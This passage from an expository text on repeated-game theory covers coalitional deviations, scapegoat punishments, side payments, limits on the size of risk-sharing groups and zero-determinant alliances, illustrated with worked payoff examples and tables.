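This seems to remove Barrett's limit, but whether it does depends on who must agree to call off a punishment. Froyn and Hovi required only that the punishers prefer to punish, since one objection is enough to prevent a unanimous pardon. Barrett had rejected punishment by part of the group because the innocent members who keep cooperating lose from it. In the example, seven innocent players each get 3.2 instead of 4. If each paid 0.1 for a pardon, they would each get 3.9, and the two punishers would each get 4.35 instead of 4.2. Barrett showed that if the innocent members can make such payments, the limit is (b + c)/d again. Separate groups have the same weakness, since members of the second group could pay the first group's punishers to forgive. Schemes with few punishers therefore work best where payments between members are difficult or where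 the members do not negotiate about each breach.

They also need quick detection. Asheim and Holtsmark, whose 2009 work Fujita and Takashima summarise, let countries choose how much to cut emissions and found that full participation with efficient cuts is possible if δ is high enough. A long delay between a breach and its punishment lowers δ, so the members must settle for smaller cuts. The Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period lasted five years, and nobody could detect a breach until two or three years after it ended. With an eight-year lag, a country that weights each year at 0.97 of the one before has a δ of 0.78, just above the contribution game's threshold of 0.75. At 0.96 a year, δ is 0.72 and the agreement fails.

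### A group against a single opponent

Renegotiation can reverse the effect of group size even when it sets no upper limit on that size. In *Group Cooperation against an Incumbent*, Cheikbossian (2019) studied n players who compete with a single opponent for a prize that the whole winning side enjoys, as when several environmental organisations lobby against an industry. The group's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. The opponent plays its best reply in every round, which makes it an outsider in the sense used for type-k equilibrium.

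Suppose the prize is worth 1 to each group member and to the opponent. Without cooperation, the members free-ride on one another, and the group wins half the time regardless of its size. With cooperation, a group of n members wins with probability n/(n + 1). In a group of ten, each member's payoff is about 0.83 with cooperation and 0.48 without it. A member who contributes nothing for one round while the others cooperate gets 0.9 in that round.

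With permanent punishment, members of larger groups need less patience to cooperate, since they have more to lose and gain less from cheating. To allow for renegotiation, Cheikbossian used a strategy in which some members stop contributing for one round after a breach. At most about half the group can credibly do this. In a group of ten, five punishers would each get 0.833, slightly more than the 0.826 they would get by forgiving, but six would each get only 0.8. The table gives the lowest δ that sustains full cooperation, calculated from Cheikbossian's formulas.

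| Group members | Permanent punishment | Punishment that members would not call off |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

In a large group, the remaining half still wins most of the time, so the punishment does a cheat very little harm. Cooperation is possible at any size, but members of a group of a hundred must be extremely patient. The published version, *Group cooperation against a hegemon* (Cheikbossian, 2021), reports the same reversal and also finds that in both cases cooperation is easier when members value the prize more highly relative to their opponent.

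Small groups do not follow the pattern exactly, because the number of punishers must be a whole number. In a group of three, only one member can punish, and cooperation needs a δ of 0.88. In a group of four, two can punish, and 0.56 is enough.

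## Deviations agreed by several members at once

The patience tests so far check whether one member would gain by cheating alone, but members can also plan a breach together. If two of the ten contributors agree to keep their money for a round, each gets 1 + 8 × 0.4 = 4.2 instead of 4. A member who cheats alone gets more, 4.6, but in other games cheating is profitable only when two or more players do it together. Li and Kendall required that the k insiders not want to deviate as a whole, and renegotiation also concerns the whole group. Neither idea covers two insiders who deviate together against the other eight.

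### What the deviators can promise one another

Whether a joint deviation succeeds depends on what its members can promise each other, and game theorists have made different assumptions about this. Farrell and Maskin's prisoners' dilemma, in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 0, illustrates the differences. The threat of permanent defection deters each player from deviating alone if δ is at least 1/3.

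Robert Aumann introduced strong equilibrium in 1959, defining it as one in which no coalition can change its strategies and make all its members better off while everyone else's strategies stay the same. The threat of permanent defection meets this condition in the prisoners' dilemma, because no plan can give both players more than 2. Aumann's *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (1960) describes the main result of the 1959 paper, which is that the average payoffs from strong equilibria of the repeated game correspond to "acceptable" outcomes of a single play. These are roughly the outcomes that the other players can stop any coalition from improving on.

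Strong perfect equilibrium applies the same test after every history, including those in which somebody has cheated. Permanent defection fails this test because both players would gain by agreeing to cooperate again after a breach. Farrell and Maskin's one-round punishment, in which the victim defects while the cheat cooperates, passes at the same δ because no joint plan can then help the cheat without hurting the victim. Rubinstein's *Strong perfect equilibrium in supergames* (1980) finds that the stricter test excludes no payoffs if players care only about long-run averages. It can exclude some if they also care about gains over a finite number of rounds.

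Both concepts let the deviators bind themselves to a plan for the rest of the game, even one that some of them will later want to break. Moreno and Wooders (1996) explain that many theorists find this too strong because an agreement has to withstand even deviations that are themselves unstable. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, assumed instead that players can talk freely but cannot make binding commitments. A coalition-proof equilibrium only has to withstand self-enforcing deviations, meaning those from which no smaller group of the deviators would break away in the same self-enforcing way.

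The one-shot prisoners' dilemma has no strong equilibrium. Either player would gain by defecting from mutual cooperation, and both would gain by switching together from mutual defection to cooperation. But mutual defection is coalition-proof, because each player would break an agreement to cooperate.

Ali and Liu's perfect coalitional equilibrium lets deviators make agreements for the current round only. A plan specifies what everyone does after every history. A coalition can depart from it today, but from tomorrow its members face whatever the plan prescribes after such a departure. The departure pays only if, for every member i,

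(1 − δ)vᵢ(a′) + δUᵢ(a′) > Uᵢ.

Here vᵢ(a′) is i's payoff today from the deviation a′, Uᵢ(a′) is i's average payoff afterwards under the plan, and Uᵢ is i's average payoff if nobody deviates. The plan is a perfect coalitional equilibrium if no coalition can satisfy this inequality after any history.

| Concept | What deviators can agree on | When the plan must withstand them |
|---|---|---|
| Strong equilibrium | Any strategies for the rest of the game | At the start |
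| Strong perfect equilibrium | Any strategies for the rest of the game | After every history |
| Coalition-proof equilibrium | Only agreements that no smaller group of them would break | In single-round and finite games |
| Perfect coalitional equilibrium | Actions for the current round | After every history |

Ali and Liu acknowledge that their concept may give deviators too much power within a round, because a coalition need not worry that some of its members will abandon the joint deviation. They also studied a coalition-proof version and found that the two concepts support the same payoffs as δ approaches 1. In a variant by the game theorist Joseph Greenberg, cautious players deviate only if they would gain under every continuation his theory allows. Ali and Liu proved that this variant produces the same paths of play as their concept.

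### Three roommates

Ali and Liu introduce the idea with an example in which Ann, Bella and Carol decide each month which two of them will share a room. The person left out gets a payoff of 1, and the roommates' payoffs depend on which two share.

| Arrangement | Ann gets | Bella gets | Carol gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bella share | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bella and Carol share | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ann and Carol share | 2 | 1 | 3 |

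In a single month, no arrangement is stable. If Ann and Bella share, Bella and Carol both gain by moving in together. Ann and Carol then both gain by sharing without Bella, and after that Ann and Bella both gain by sharing without Carol.

Over many months, the three can agree on this plan. Ann and Bella share until Bella and Carol deviate. From the following month, Ann and Carol share, and Bella is left out. Bella therefore gets 3 for one month and 1 from then on, instead of a steady 2, and she refuses if

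3(1 − δ) + δ ≤ 2,

which means δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.6, for instance, deviating is worth 1.8 to her. Carol would gladly deviate, since she would get 2 for a month and then 3 from then on instead of 1. But she needs Bella's consent.

The punishment must also deter joint deviations. Once Ann and Carol share, Ann and Bella would both gain by moving in together. If they do, the plan has Bella and Carol share and leaves Ann out. If Ann and Carol then break up that pair, the plan returns to Ann and Bella sharing and leaves Carol out. In each case, one of the two deviators gets 3 for a month and 1 afterwards, the same trade-off Bella faced.

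The plan works because nothing binds Carol to Bella next month, when Carol prefers Ann. If the deviators, Bella and Carol, could sign a permanent lease, they would get 3 and 2 every month instead of 2 and 1, and the plan would fail.

### Punishing one member of each coalition

The roommates' plan works because one deviator pays for the deviation and the other does not. Ali and Liu call the deviator who pays a scapegoat. Economist Peter DeMarzo had already studied scapegoats in finite games in 1992, and Ali and Liu generalised the device to infinitely repeated games:

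1. For every history and every coalition of two or more players, the plan names one member as the scapegoat.
2. If the coalition deviates, everyone responds as if the scapegoat had deviated alone. They hold the scapegoat to the minimax payoff for a time, then move to an arrangement that the scapegoat likes less than the original one.
3. The other deviators go unpunished.

The scapegoat, the coalition member who would be punished for a joint deviation, knows this in advance and refuses to take part. A coalition needs the consent of all its members, so one refusal blocks the deviation. The other players must be able to see who deviated together, which Ali and Liu assume.

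By their Theorem 1, coalitions then make no difference to what very patient players can achieve, as long as no two players have the same interests. Every list of payoffs that Fudenberg and Maskin's folk theorem allows is possible in a perfect coalitional equilibrium if δ is high enough.

The ten contributors can combine Froyn and Hovi's punishment with a scapegoat. In the punishment, only two members keep their money for a round, which deters a lone cheat if δ is at least 0.75. If two members cheat together, each gains only 0.2, and one of them, the scapegoat, is punished as if they had cheated alone. The scapegoat would get 3.2 instead of 4 in the next round, so they refuse to join. If all ten consider calling off a punishment, the two members who would keep their money refuse, because they would get 4 instead of 4.2. No coalition can gain by departing from this plan, so all ten can cooperate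 at δ = 0.75.

Barrett's limit of three does not apply here because Ali and Liu's players cannot replace the plan. They can all ignore a punishment for one round, but they cannot agree to change what everyone expects afterwards. A pardon is therefore itself a breach, and somebody can be punished for it under the plan. The main dispute between this approach and the theory of renegotiation is whether a group can keep to such expectations after everybody has agreed to disregard them.

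The scapegoat, the member punished for a joint deviation, can need more patience than a player who cheats alone, because allies can make cheating more rewarding. In the prisoners' game, X gains 1 by cheating on Y while the police player, Z, plays L. If Z plays R in that round, X and Z each get 2, compared with 0 under the prisoners' agreement. The threat of permanent defection deters X from cheating alone if δ is at least 1/4, but from cheating with Z's help only if δ is at least 2/5. Z cannot be the scapegoat, because the agreement already holds Z to the minimax payoff.

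### Members whose interests coincide

No deviator can be made a scapegoat if any punishment hurts all the deviators equally. Ali and Liu show this with a game in which two players get 1 each if they choose U and L, and 0 otherwise. Choosing D and R instead is a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, since neither player can gain by switching alone. So if only individuals can deviate, every average payoff between 0 and 1 is possible in the repeated game.

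Once the pair can deviate together, only the payoff of 1 remains. Let w be the lowest payoff that any perfect coalitional equilibrium gives them. In the equilibrium that gives w, they can switch to U and L today and get 1. The plan then continues with some other equilibrium, which gives them at least w. They refrain only if

w ≥ (1 − δ) + δw,

and this means w ≥ 1. The punishment fails because both players would rather depart from it.

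The same reasoning applies to Fudenberg and Maskin's three-player matching game. If the players can deviate together, each gets 1 in every round, compared with a floor of 1/4 when they can only deviate individually.

Theorem 1 covers these cases too. Two players have equivalent utilities if one player's payoff is always a fixed positive multiple of the other's plus a constant. No plan can push such players below the payoff they can secure by acting as a single player. Any conflict of interest between them, however small, removes this protection if the players are patient enough. If U and R give the two players −0.01 and 0.01 instead of 0 each, perfect coalitional equilibria can hold both players' payoffs close to 0, because the plan can now punish one player more than the other.

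Players with different interests can also lose this flexibility by adopting a plan that always treats them alike. Ali and Liu call a plan strongly symmetric if everyone takes the same action after every history. By their Theorem 3, a strongly symmetric perfect coalitional equilibrium exists only if no coalition could profitably deviate from the best symmetric outcome in the stage game, even without the threat of future punishment.

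The prisoners' dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 fails this condition, because each player gains by defecting from mutual cooperation in a single round. The permanent-punishment strategy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if δ is at least 1/3, but it is not a perfect coalitional equilibrium for any δ. After a breach, it requires both players to defect forever and get 0. If they instead cooperate for one round before returning to defection, each averages 2(1 − δ), which is more than 0. Milder symmetric punishments have the same problem, because whenever both players get less than 2, they can gain together by cooperating today.

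Li and Kendall's prisoners have the same difficulty. After a breach, X and Y get −3 each per round from permanent defection, but each would get 0 in any round in which both cooperated. The pair therefore gains by abandoning the punishment together, although it has no profitable joint deviation while nobody has cheated. X and Y can fix this by punishing only the cheat, who plays C for one round while the victim plays D, after which both return to C. The cheat gets −5 in that round and the victim 1, so the victim has no reason to skip the punishment. The cheat could play D instead and get −3, but would then face the same punishment a round later. Accepting it at once is at least as good if −5 ≥ −3 − 5δ, or δ ≥ 2/5. The prisoners therefore need a δ of at least 2/5, instead of 1/4, to protect both their agreement and its punishment from any deviation by X, Y or the pair.

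Some symmetric outcomes are easier to protect from joint deviations if the only coalition ignored is the whole group. *Simple Coalitional Strategy Profiles in Repeated Games* (2015) considers firms that repeatedly choose their output and split the monopoly profit equally. Various strategies can sustain this outcome so that, after any history, no coalition smaller than the entire industry would deviate.

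### Side payments, public and secret

Coalition members could try to overcome the scapegoat's refusal by paying the scapegoat. Ali and Liu found that whether this works depends on whether the other players can see the payments.

In one example, a firm buys up to 10 units each month from two suppliers, S1 and S2. Each unit is worth $1 to the firm and costs the suppliers nothing. If the suppliers compete, the firm gets the entire $10, because it can buy everything from whichever supplier charges less. Suppose instead that all three agree that the firm gets $4 and each supplier gets $3. The firm and S1 can then cut out S2 and share the $10.

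When everyone can see how the deviating members split the money, the plan can depend on the firm's share. If the firm takes $4 or more, competition returns for good, and S1 gets nothing from then on. If it takes less than $4, everyone ignores the deviation and the agreement continues. The table shows average payoffs at δ = 2/3, where the agreement is worth 4 to the firm and 3 to S1.

| How the firm and S1 divide the $10 | What happens afterwards | Firm's average | S1's average | Who refuses |
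|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 and $7 | The agreement continues | 3.67 | 4.33 | The firm |
| $4 and $6 | Competition | 8 | 2 | S1 |
| $8 and $2 | Competition | 9.33 | 0.67 | S1 |

Whatever the division, one of the two does worse than under the agreement. If competition follows, S1 can get at most 6 for one month, so the plan works if 6(1 − δ) ≤ 3, or δ ≥ 1/2.

If the payments are secret, the others see only that the firm and S1 have dealt with each other. Suppose competition follows every such deal. At δ = 2/3, the firm can pay S1 the full $10 this month and then collect $10 in every later month. The discounted average is $3.33 for S1 and $6.67 for the firm, so both gain.

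No other response would save the agreement. The firm and S1 could earn $10 a month between them by trading only with each other. If a plan gives them less in total, then after some history they can raise their combined payoff by deviating for one month, even allowing for the plan's response. They can divide that gain through a secret payment so that both are better off. Every plan that survives must therefore give the firm and S1 a total of at least $10, which leaves nothing for S2. By the same reasoning, it must also give the firm and S2 at least $10, which leaves nothing for S1.

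Theorems 4 and 5 generalise the two cases. With public payments, patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above their individual minimax payoffs, even if their interests would coincide without payments. Once members of a coalition can pay one another, their interests are no longer identical, so there is always a member who can be made the scapegoat. With secret payments, a coalition acts like a single player who maximises the members' total, and no plan can push that total below what the coalition can secure. Here a plan can depend only on what everyone can see.

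Secret payments would ruin the prisoners' agreement. At δ = 1/2, X gains 1 now by cheating on Y but suffers later losses worth 3, for a net loss of 2. Z gains 4 now and later gains worth 6, for a total of 10. Any bribe from Z to X between 2 and 10 therefore leaves both better off. More generally, X and Z can together hold Y to −3, and the three payoffs always add up to zero, so X and Z can secure a total of 3. If they can pay each other secretly, no plan gives Y more than −3 at any δ, which is what Y gets without an agreement.

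The ten contributors are less vulnerable to joint deviations. If the other players all keep their money, each member of a coalition of size s can secure 0.4s, or 1 if s is below three. Members of any coalition smaller than ten earn more than this when everybody contributes, so patient players can sustain full cooperation even if any such coalition can make secret payments.

Barrett objected to punishment by only two members because the others could pay them to forgive. If the payments are public, the plan can prevent the pardon. Suppose δ is 0.75 and the plan names one of the pardoners as the next scapegoat. A punisher who risks this role needs at least 0.8 to agree, 0.2 to give up the punishment and 0.6 to cover the loss next round. The other eight must then pay an average of 0.2 each. A member who pays 0.2 gains 0.6 from the pardon but would lose 0.6 as the next scapegoat. Whatever payments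 they agree on, the plan can choose a scapegoat who gains nothing overall.

If all ten members can pay one another secretly, the group can secure a total of 40 in every round. This rules out a punishment round in which two members keep their money, because that round would total only 34. The only punishments left are those that move money from the cheat to the others without reducing contributions.

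Ali and Liu apply these results to wages. Suppose firm A gains 10 from its first worker and 4 from its second, firm B gains 9 and 3, and further workers would add less. There are three workers, who care only about pay. If each firm can make secret offers, competition sets every worker's wage between 3, the value of a fourth worker, and 4, the value of the third. If wages are public, patient players can sustain any division of the total of 23 that gives everyone something. Workers can keep pay high by threatening a return to the competitive level if anyone accepts a poaching offer. Firms can also keep pay low by threatening a bidding war if one of them poaches.

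Transparency thus allows either side to collude. Workers have more to gain from it when they are plentiful or when each extra worker adds much less than the one before, because competition would otherwise push their pay down. Firms have more to gain when workers are scarce, because secret offers would then drive wages up.

### Groups that leave and go on cooperating

In Ali and Liu's model, deviators return to the common plan after each deviation. A group of members might instead leave for good and keep cooperating among themselves. *Group Formation in Risk-Sharing Arrangements* (Genicot and Ray, 2003) studies this possibility among villagers who insure each other against bad harvests.

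Each season, each of n villagers has a high income h with probability p and a low income ℓ otherwise. Their incomes are independent of one another, and nobody can store produce. Villagers dislike risk, so they gain from an agreement in which those with high incomes help the rest. But a villager with a high income is tempted to keep all of it.

If only individuals can leave, larger groups are easier to hold together. Genicot and Ray measured the need for insurance, θ, by how much more an extra unit of income is worth in a bad season than in a good one, as a proportion. They proved that some insurance is possible among n villagers who treat each other equally if and only if

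θ > (1 − δ) / (δp(1 − pⁿ⁻¹)).

In one example, δ is 0.83, incomes are 3 with probability 0.4 and 2 otherwise, and θ is about 0.91. The right-hand side is 0.85 for a pair, 0.61 for three villagers and 0.51 for ten, so groups of all three sizes satisfy the condition.

The result changes if subgroups can leave. To exclude empty threats, Genicot and Ray defined stability one size at a time. An individual alone is stable. A group of two is stable if it has an insurance agreement that neither member would leave to be alone. A group of three is stable if no lucky individual or lucky pair would leave, counting pairs only if they are themselves stable, and so on for larger groups. Formally, when t is the amount that each lucky member pays, the condition is

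(1 − δ)u(h − t) + δv(n) ≥ (1 − δ)u(h) + δv(s)

for every stable size s that the lucky members could form. Here u is the utility from one season's consumption, and v(n) and v(s) are the average utilities from belonging to groups of n and s. The definition resembles coalition-proof equilibrium, since it counts only credible departures.

The table gives the results for up to ten villagers. Gains are shown as a percentage of what a village of ten would gain from sharing all income equally, compared with no insurance.

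| Group size | Gain if only individuals can leave | Gain if subgroups can leave |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 50% | 38% |
| 4 | 61% | Unstable |
| 6 | 75% | Unstable |
| 10 | 85% | Unstable |

Three villagers insure each other less fully once subgroups can leave, because two lucky members can threaten to continue as a pair. Groups of four to ten cannot hold together. Ten villagers do best by forming three groups of three, with one person left over. On average, they get 34% of the possible gain instead of 85%.

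Genicot and Ray proved that stable groups always have a maximum size, however large the village. They argued by contradiction. Risk-sharing has diminishing returns, so a group of a thousand spreads risk only slightly better than a group of five hundred. If stable groups could be of any size, some stable group of size s would achieve nearly all the insurance available to stable groups. In a much larger group, whenever s members are lucky at the same time, they can leave together, keep their income this season and lose almost nothing later. The larger group therefore can't ask them to pay more than a tiny amount. In a very large group, at least s members are lucky in almost every season, so its members hardly ever pay more than that. Such a group provides less insurance than the group of s, so it is unstable.

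The size of the subgroup that leaves can be calculated in a simpler version, where members always share their income equally and have quadratic utility. A group of n is then stable if, for every s from 1 to n − 1,

C/s + s/n ≥ 2/θ + 1, where C = δp(1 − p)/(1 − δ).

Suppose δ is 0.99, p is 1/2 and θ is 10. Then C is 24.75 and the right-hand side is 1.2. A single lucky member never wants to leave, whatever the size of the group, because the left-hand side is above 24. A group of 68 also passes the test for every s above 1. But in a group of 69, 41 lucky members would leave together, because the left-hand side falls to 1.198. Even if the need for insurance were unlimited, no group of more than 99 people could sustain such an agreement.

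A greater need for insurance, θ, can break up a group, because it also makes smaller groups viable. In a village of three, with the same δ and p as in the earlier example, Genicot and Ray found that no insurance was possible at θ = 0.6. At 0.72, three villagers could form a stable group but two could not. At 0.91 both sizes were stable, and at 1.64 the pair was stable but the group of three was not. At 2.66 both were stable again.

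These results assume that members treat each other equally. Unequal treatment can hold a larger group together, for the same reason that a scapegoat can. With incomes of 3.1 and 1.9, and θ at 1.13, a group of three villagers is unstable under equal treatment because two lucky ones would leave together. The group can prevent this by picking one of the two at random to pay 0.33 while the other pays 0.13. The one who pays less prefers to stay, and the one who pays more does not want to leave alone.

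But the maximum size of a stable group is still finite when members are treated unequally, because villagers who are treated too badly can form a stable group of their own. Genicot and Ray showed that if the members of a stable group are ranked from worst off to best off, the member in position s must get at least the average payoff of the best-paid stable group of the largest stable size up to s. A large group can therefore treat only a few members badly.

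### Leaving for a group just as good

Genicot and Ray's villagers can leave only with members of their present group. In *Trust in Risk Sharing*, Cole, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied a very large society in which people who leave may find new partners and start the same kind of agreement again. They call the probability of success, π, the society's level of trust. Those who fail have no insurance from then on.

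In their simplest model, people insure each other in pairs, and whenever one partner has a high income the other has a low one. The lucky partner pays x to the other. Let V(x) be the average utility from this agreement and V(0) the average utility without insurance. The lucky partner stays if

(1 − δ)[u(h) − u(h − x)] ≤ δ(1 − π)[V(x) − V(0)].

The left-hand side is the gain from keeping the money this season. The right-hand side is the loss afterwards, which shrinks as trust rises because the deviator is more likely to find another partner. When π is 0, the condition is the usual one in which a deviator loses all insurance permanently. When π is 1, a deviator loses nothing, so no fixed payment is possible.

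Suppose the incomes are 1.5 and 0.5, utility is logarithmic and δ is 0.9. If π is at most 0.69, partners can share their income equally, with the richer one paying the other 0.5. As π rises from 0.69 to 0.75, the largest sustainable payment falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Above 0.75, the best agreements postpone insurance for new partners. If π is 1, new partners do not help each other for two seasons, help each other a little in the third, and pay 0.4 in later seasons. A cheat who finds a new partner has to go through the waiting period again, which restores the deterrent that is lost when new partners trust each other immediately.

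Cole and colleagues therefore describe trust as a double-edged sword, because it makes agreements easier to start but harder to enforce. In this example, a person without a partner gains overall from more trust until π reaches 0.75. Beyond that point, the loss from postponing insurance cancels out any further gain.

An agreement is a social norm if nobody gains by leaving and restarting the same agreement elsewhere. It is a strong social norm if, in addition, partners cannot find a better agreement that would hold, given what everyone else is doing. These two standards resemble Farrell and Maskin's weak and strong tests. Strong social norms, like strongly renegotiation-proof equilibria, do not always exist. In the example, there are none when π is above 0.75.

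The full model has large groups instead of pairs. Trust limits how much members share and how soon, but not how many people belong. If one person would gain by leaving, so would many others in the same position, and in a very large society they can form a group that insures them just as well as the old one. Smaller groups are no less effective in this model, so leaving does not become more attractive as the original group grows.

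Studies of villages give some support to the view that groups are limited in size. *Economic risk sharing revisited*, by Bold and Broer, explains that the size of insurance groups is limited if households can choose whom they share risks with. According to Cole and colleagues, Bold and Broer's estimates for Indian villages produce small stable groups. The resulting consumption patterns fit the village data better than those of the standard model, in which a household that cheats has to manage alone.

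### When splinter groups limit size

Genicot and Ray's limit on group size depends on the lucky members gaining at once by jointly keeping their money, and then being able to insure each other almost as well as before. Ali and Liu's deviators lack the second advantage because the common plan determines what happens after they deviate, including the punishment of a scapegoat. Ali and Liu's results therefore put no limit on group size.

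In the contribution game, any coalition that gains from a joint deviation is too small to cooperate profitably on its own. If s members keep their money in the same round, each saves 1 and loses the 0.4s that their contributions would have returned to each of them. They gain only if 0.4s is less than 1, so only one or two members can gain, while the minimum viable size is three. Three members who stop contributing lose 0.2 each at once, and they lose again in later rounds if the rest stop too.

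The same holds for any fixed return m per unit. A coalition of s members gains in the current round from a joint breach only if ms is less than 1, but it can sustain contributions of its own afterwards only if ms is more than 1. The threat of permanently ending cooperation therefore deters every coalition from starting a breach whenever it deters a single member. Insurance is different because 41 lucky villagers can profit from refusing to help the other 28 and still form a good insurance group.

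## What a subgroup can make outsiders do

The insiders considered so far punish only one another, so outsiders are free to keep their money. A group can also respond to what outsiders do, and so change which action gives an outsider the highest payoff. In the contribution game, however, three insiders who threatened to stop contributing unless a fourth player joined would not want to carry out the threat, because they gain by contributing without the fourth, as in Barrett's treaty model.

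Another line of research looks for rules that constrain other players' payoffs whatever those players do.

### Rules that tie payoffs together

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player in a repeated prisoners' dilemma can fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other does. They called such rules zero-determinant strategies, because they make a certain determinant in the mathematics equal to zero. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, extended the idea to any number of players. Player i enforces

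π₋ᵢ = sπᵢ + (1 − s)l.

Here πᵢ is i's average payoff over many rounds and π₋ᵢ is the mean of the other players' averages. Player i chooses the slope s and the baseline l, the payoff everyone gets if all players follow the same rule.

The player needs to remember only the last round. After each round, the player calculates the gap G = sπᵢ + (1 − s)l − π₋ᵢ from that round's payoffs. If the player has just contributed, they contribute again with probability 1 + φG. If they have just kept, they contribute with probability φG. Here φ is a positive number that sets the strength of the reaction. The values of s and l are feasible if some φ keeps all these probabilities between 0 and 1.

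The rule works because the sum of the gaps is bounded. On average, the probability of contributing changes by φG from one round to the next, so over M rounds it changes by φ times the sum of the gaps. A probability's net change cannot exceed 1, so the gaps add up to at most 1/φ in either direction, and their average shrinks towards zero as M grows.

The simplest case has s = 1 and φ = 1. In the contribution game, the player then contributes with probability j/9, where j is the number of the other nine players who contributed in the last round. This is proportional tit-for-tat. Suppose five of the nine always contribute and four always keep. The player contributes five ninths of the time and averages 2.67. The five contributors average 2.22 each and the four keepers 3.22, so the nine together also average 2.67.

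### One player in a growing group

A single player's control shrinks as the group grows. In *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game*, Pan, Hao and colleagues (2015) studied the diluted game, in which each contributed unit gives every player r/n. One player can sometimes hold the average payoff of all the others at a chosen level, but only if the group or r is small. By the formulas of Hilbe and colleagues, a player in a group of ten can choose any level from 1 to r if r is at most 10/9, and only some levels if r is above 10/9 but at most 10/8. At r = 4, no level is possible because one player's unit has too little effect on the others' payoffs. If the player keeps the unit, the other nine can still average 3.6 by all contributing, and if the player contributes it, they average 1.4 even if they all keep theirs.

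A player can also try to get a larger share. An extortionate strategy makes the player's surplus over the no-cooperation payoff a fixed multiple of the others' mean surplus. At r = 4, the multiple is at most 1.45 in a group of five, 1.38 in a group of ten and about 1.33 in a very large one. A player who never contributes reaches these limits, so the most extreme extortion is ordinary free riding. It gives nobody a reason to contribute, while milder versions respond to what the others do.

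### What an alliance can control

Hilbe and colleagues call a group of players who follow the same zero-determinant strategy an alliance. If k insiders do this, the outsiders' mean payoff depends on the insiders' mean payoff in the same linear way, but with a new slope:

s_A = [s(n − 1) − (k − 1)]/(n − k).

If s_A is zero, the insiders fix the outsiders' mean payoff outright. They can set it anywhere between the payoffs from no cooperation and full cooperation if

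k/n ≥ (r − 1)/r.

In the ten-player game, fixing the outsiders' average payoff at any level the insiders choose takes at least 7.5 insiders, so eight. Fixing it at some level, but not any level they choose, requires only k/n ≥ (n − 2)(r − 1)/(n + (n − 2)r). The right-hand side is 0.57 here, so six insiders are enough.

These insiders follow the same rule, but each draws separately at random whether to contribute, so in many rounds some contribute while others keep. They have more control if a single draw decides for all of them. When k insiders all contribute, the outsiders average at least 1 + 0.4k, even if they keep everything. When the insiders all keep, the outsiders average at most 0.4(10 − k), as long as k is no more than seven. If the first number is at least as large as the second, insiders who share one draw can hold the outsiders to any average between the two. The table gives the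 range for each number of insiders.

| Insiders | Outsiders' mean payoff if insiders apply the rule separately | Outsiders' mean payoff if insiders act in step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | No control | No control |
| 4 | No control | 2.4 to 2.6 |
| 5 | No control | 2.0 to 3.0 |
| 6 | 2.35 to 2.65 | 1.6 to 3.4 |
| 7 | 1.6 to 3.4 | 1.2 to 3.8 |
| 8 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |

Three players are enough to gain from cooperating with one another, but it takes four to have any control over the outsiders' average, even when they act in step. Acting in step does not reduce the number needed for full control.

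An alliance's power over outsiders also depends on the stage game. In a volunteer's dilemma, everybody gets a benefit b if at least one player pays a cost c, and further volunteers add nothing. Hilbe and colleagues found that even a large alliance has little power in this game, because any outsider can volunteer and secure b − c. An alliance can fix an outsider's payoff only if it includes every other player, and then only at b − c.

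They also simulated alliances in groups of seven, with r = 3 and outsiders who followed random rules. Extortionate alliances had the largest advantage over outsiders. But large enough alliances earned the most in absolute terms with generous strategies, which set the baseline at the full-cooperation payoff and let the insiders bear more of any shortfall. Fair and extortionate insiders retaliate when outsiders don't contribute, which also hurts their fellow insiders.

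### From average payoffs to individual choices

An enforced relation concerns the outsiders' mean payoff, so it shows what is best for them as a group. If the slope s_A is positive, they do best by raising the insiders' payoff, which they do by contributing. A single outsider may still do better by not contributing.

Proportional tit-for-tat in the contribution game shows the difference. Over many rounds, each insider contributes as often as the average outsider does. If an outsider contributes one more unit in every round, each insider therefore contributes 1/(10 − k) of a unit more, and the outsider gets back 4/(10 − k) for each unit. In effect, the outsiders play a smaller contribution game among themselves, with a fund that multiplies their units by 4 and divides the result by the number of outsiders. Contributing is worthwhile for an individual outsider only if there are fewer than four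 outsiders.

The last column of the table allows for discounting. It applies to an outsider whose fellow outsiders do not react to what it does.

| Insiders using proportional tit-for-tat | Outsider's long-run return on one unit | Lowest δ at which contributing pays |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.57 | None |
| 6 | 1.00 | None below 1 |
| 7 | 1.33 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 0.73 |
| 9 | 4.00 | 0.64 |

Seven insiders can thus make contributing the best choice for each of the other three. But the same arithmetic gives insiders a reason not to follow the rule. With eight insiders, each faces seven others who respond to what they see, so an insider also gains from every unit they contribute. Suppose one outsider contributes and the other keeps. An insider who follows the rule contributes half the time and averages 2.5, while one who contributes in every round averages 2.67, so a patient insider would rather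 not punish. But if all eight stop punishing, the outsider who keeps gets 4.6 and would get only 4 by contributing.

Hilbe and colleagues studied when players would keep to a rule that everyone else follows. In the contribution game, players would keep to a generous strategy if its slope s is above 8/9, but not to an extortionate strategy with a positive s_A. This is a condition for Nash equilibrium, so it does not require the punishments to be credible. They also suggested that insiders who dislike inequality might have little reason to leave a fair alliance, even if they could earn more outside it.

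### Capping what anyone can earn

A less ambitious aim is to ensure that no opponent can do better than under full cooperation. Li and Hao (2018), in *Cooperation Enforcement and Collusion Resistance in Repeated Public Goods Games*, call a strategy cooperation-enforcing if it contributes as long as everybody does and otherwise leaves each opponent with less than the full-cooperation payoff. The grim trigger is one example. Li and Hao proved that a single player can enforce cooperation in this sense only if r/n exceeds 1/2.

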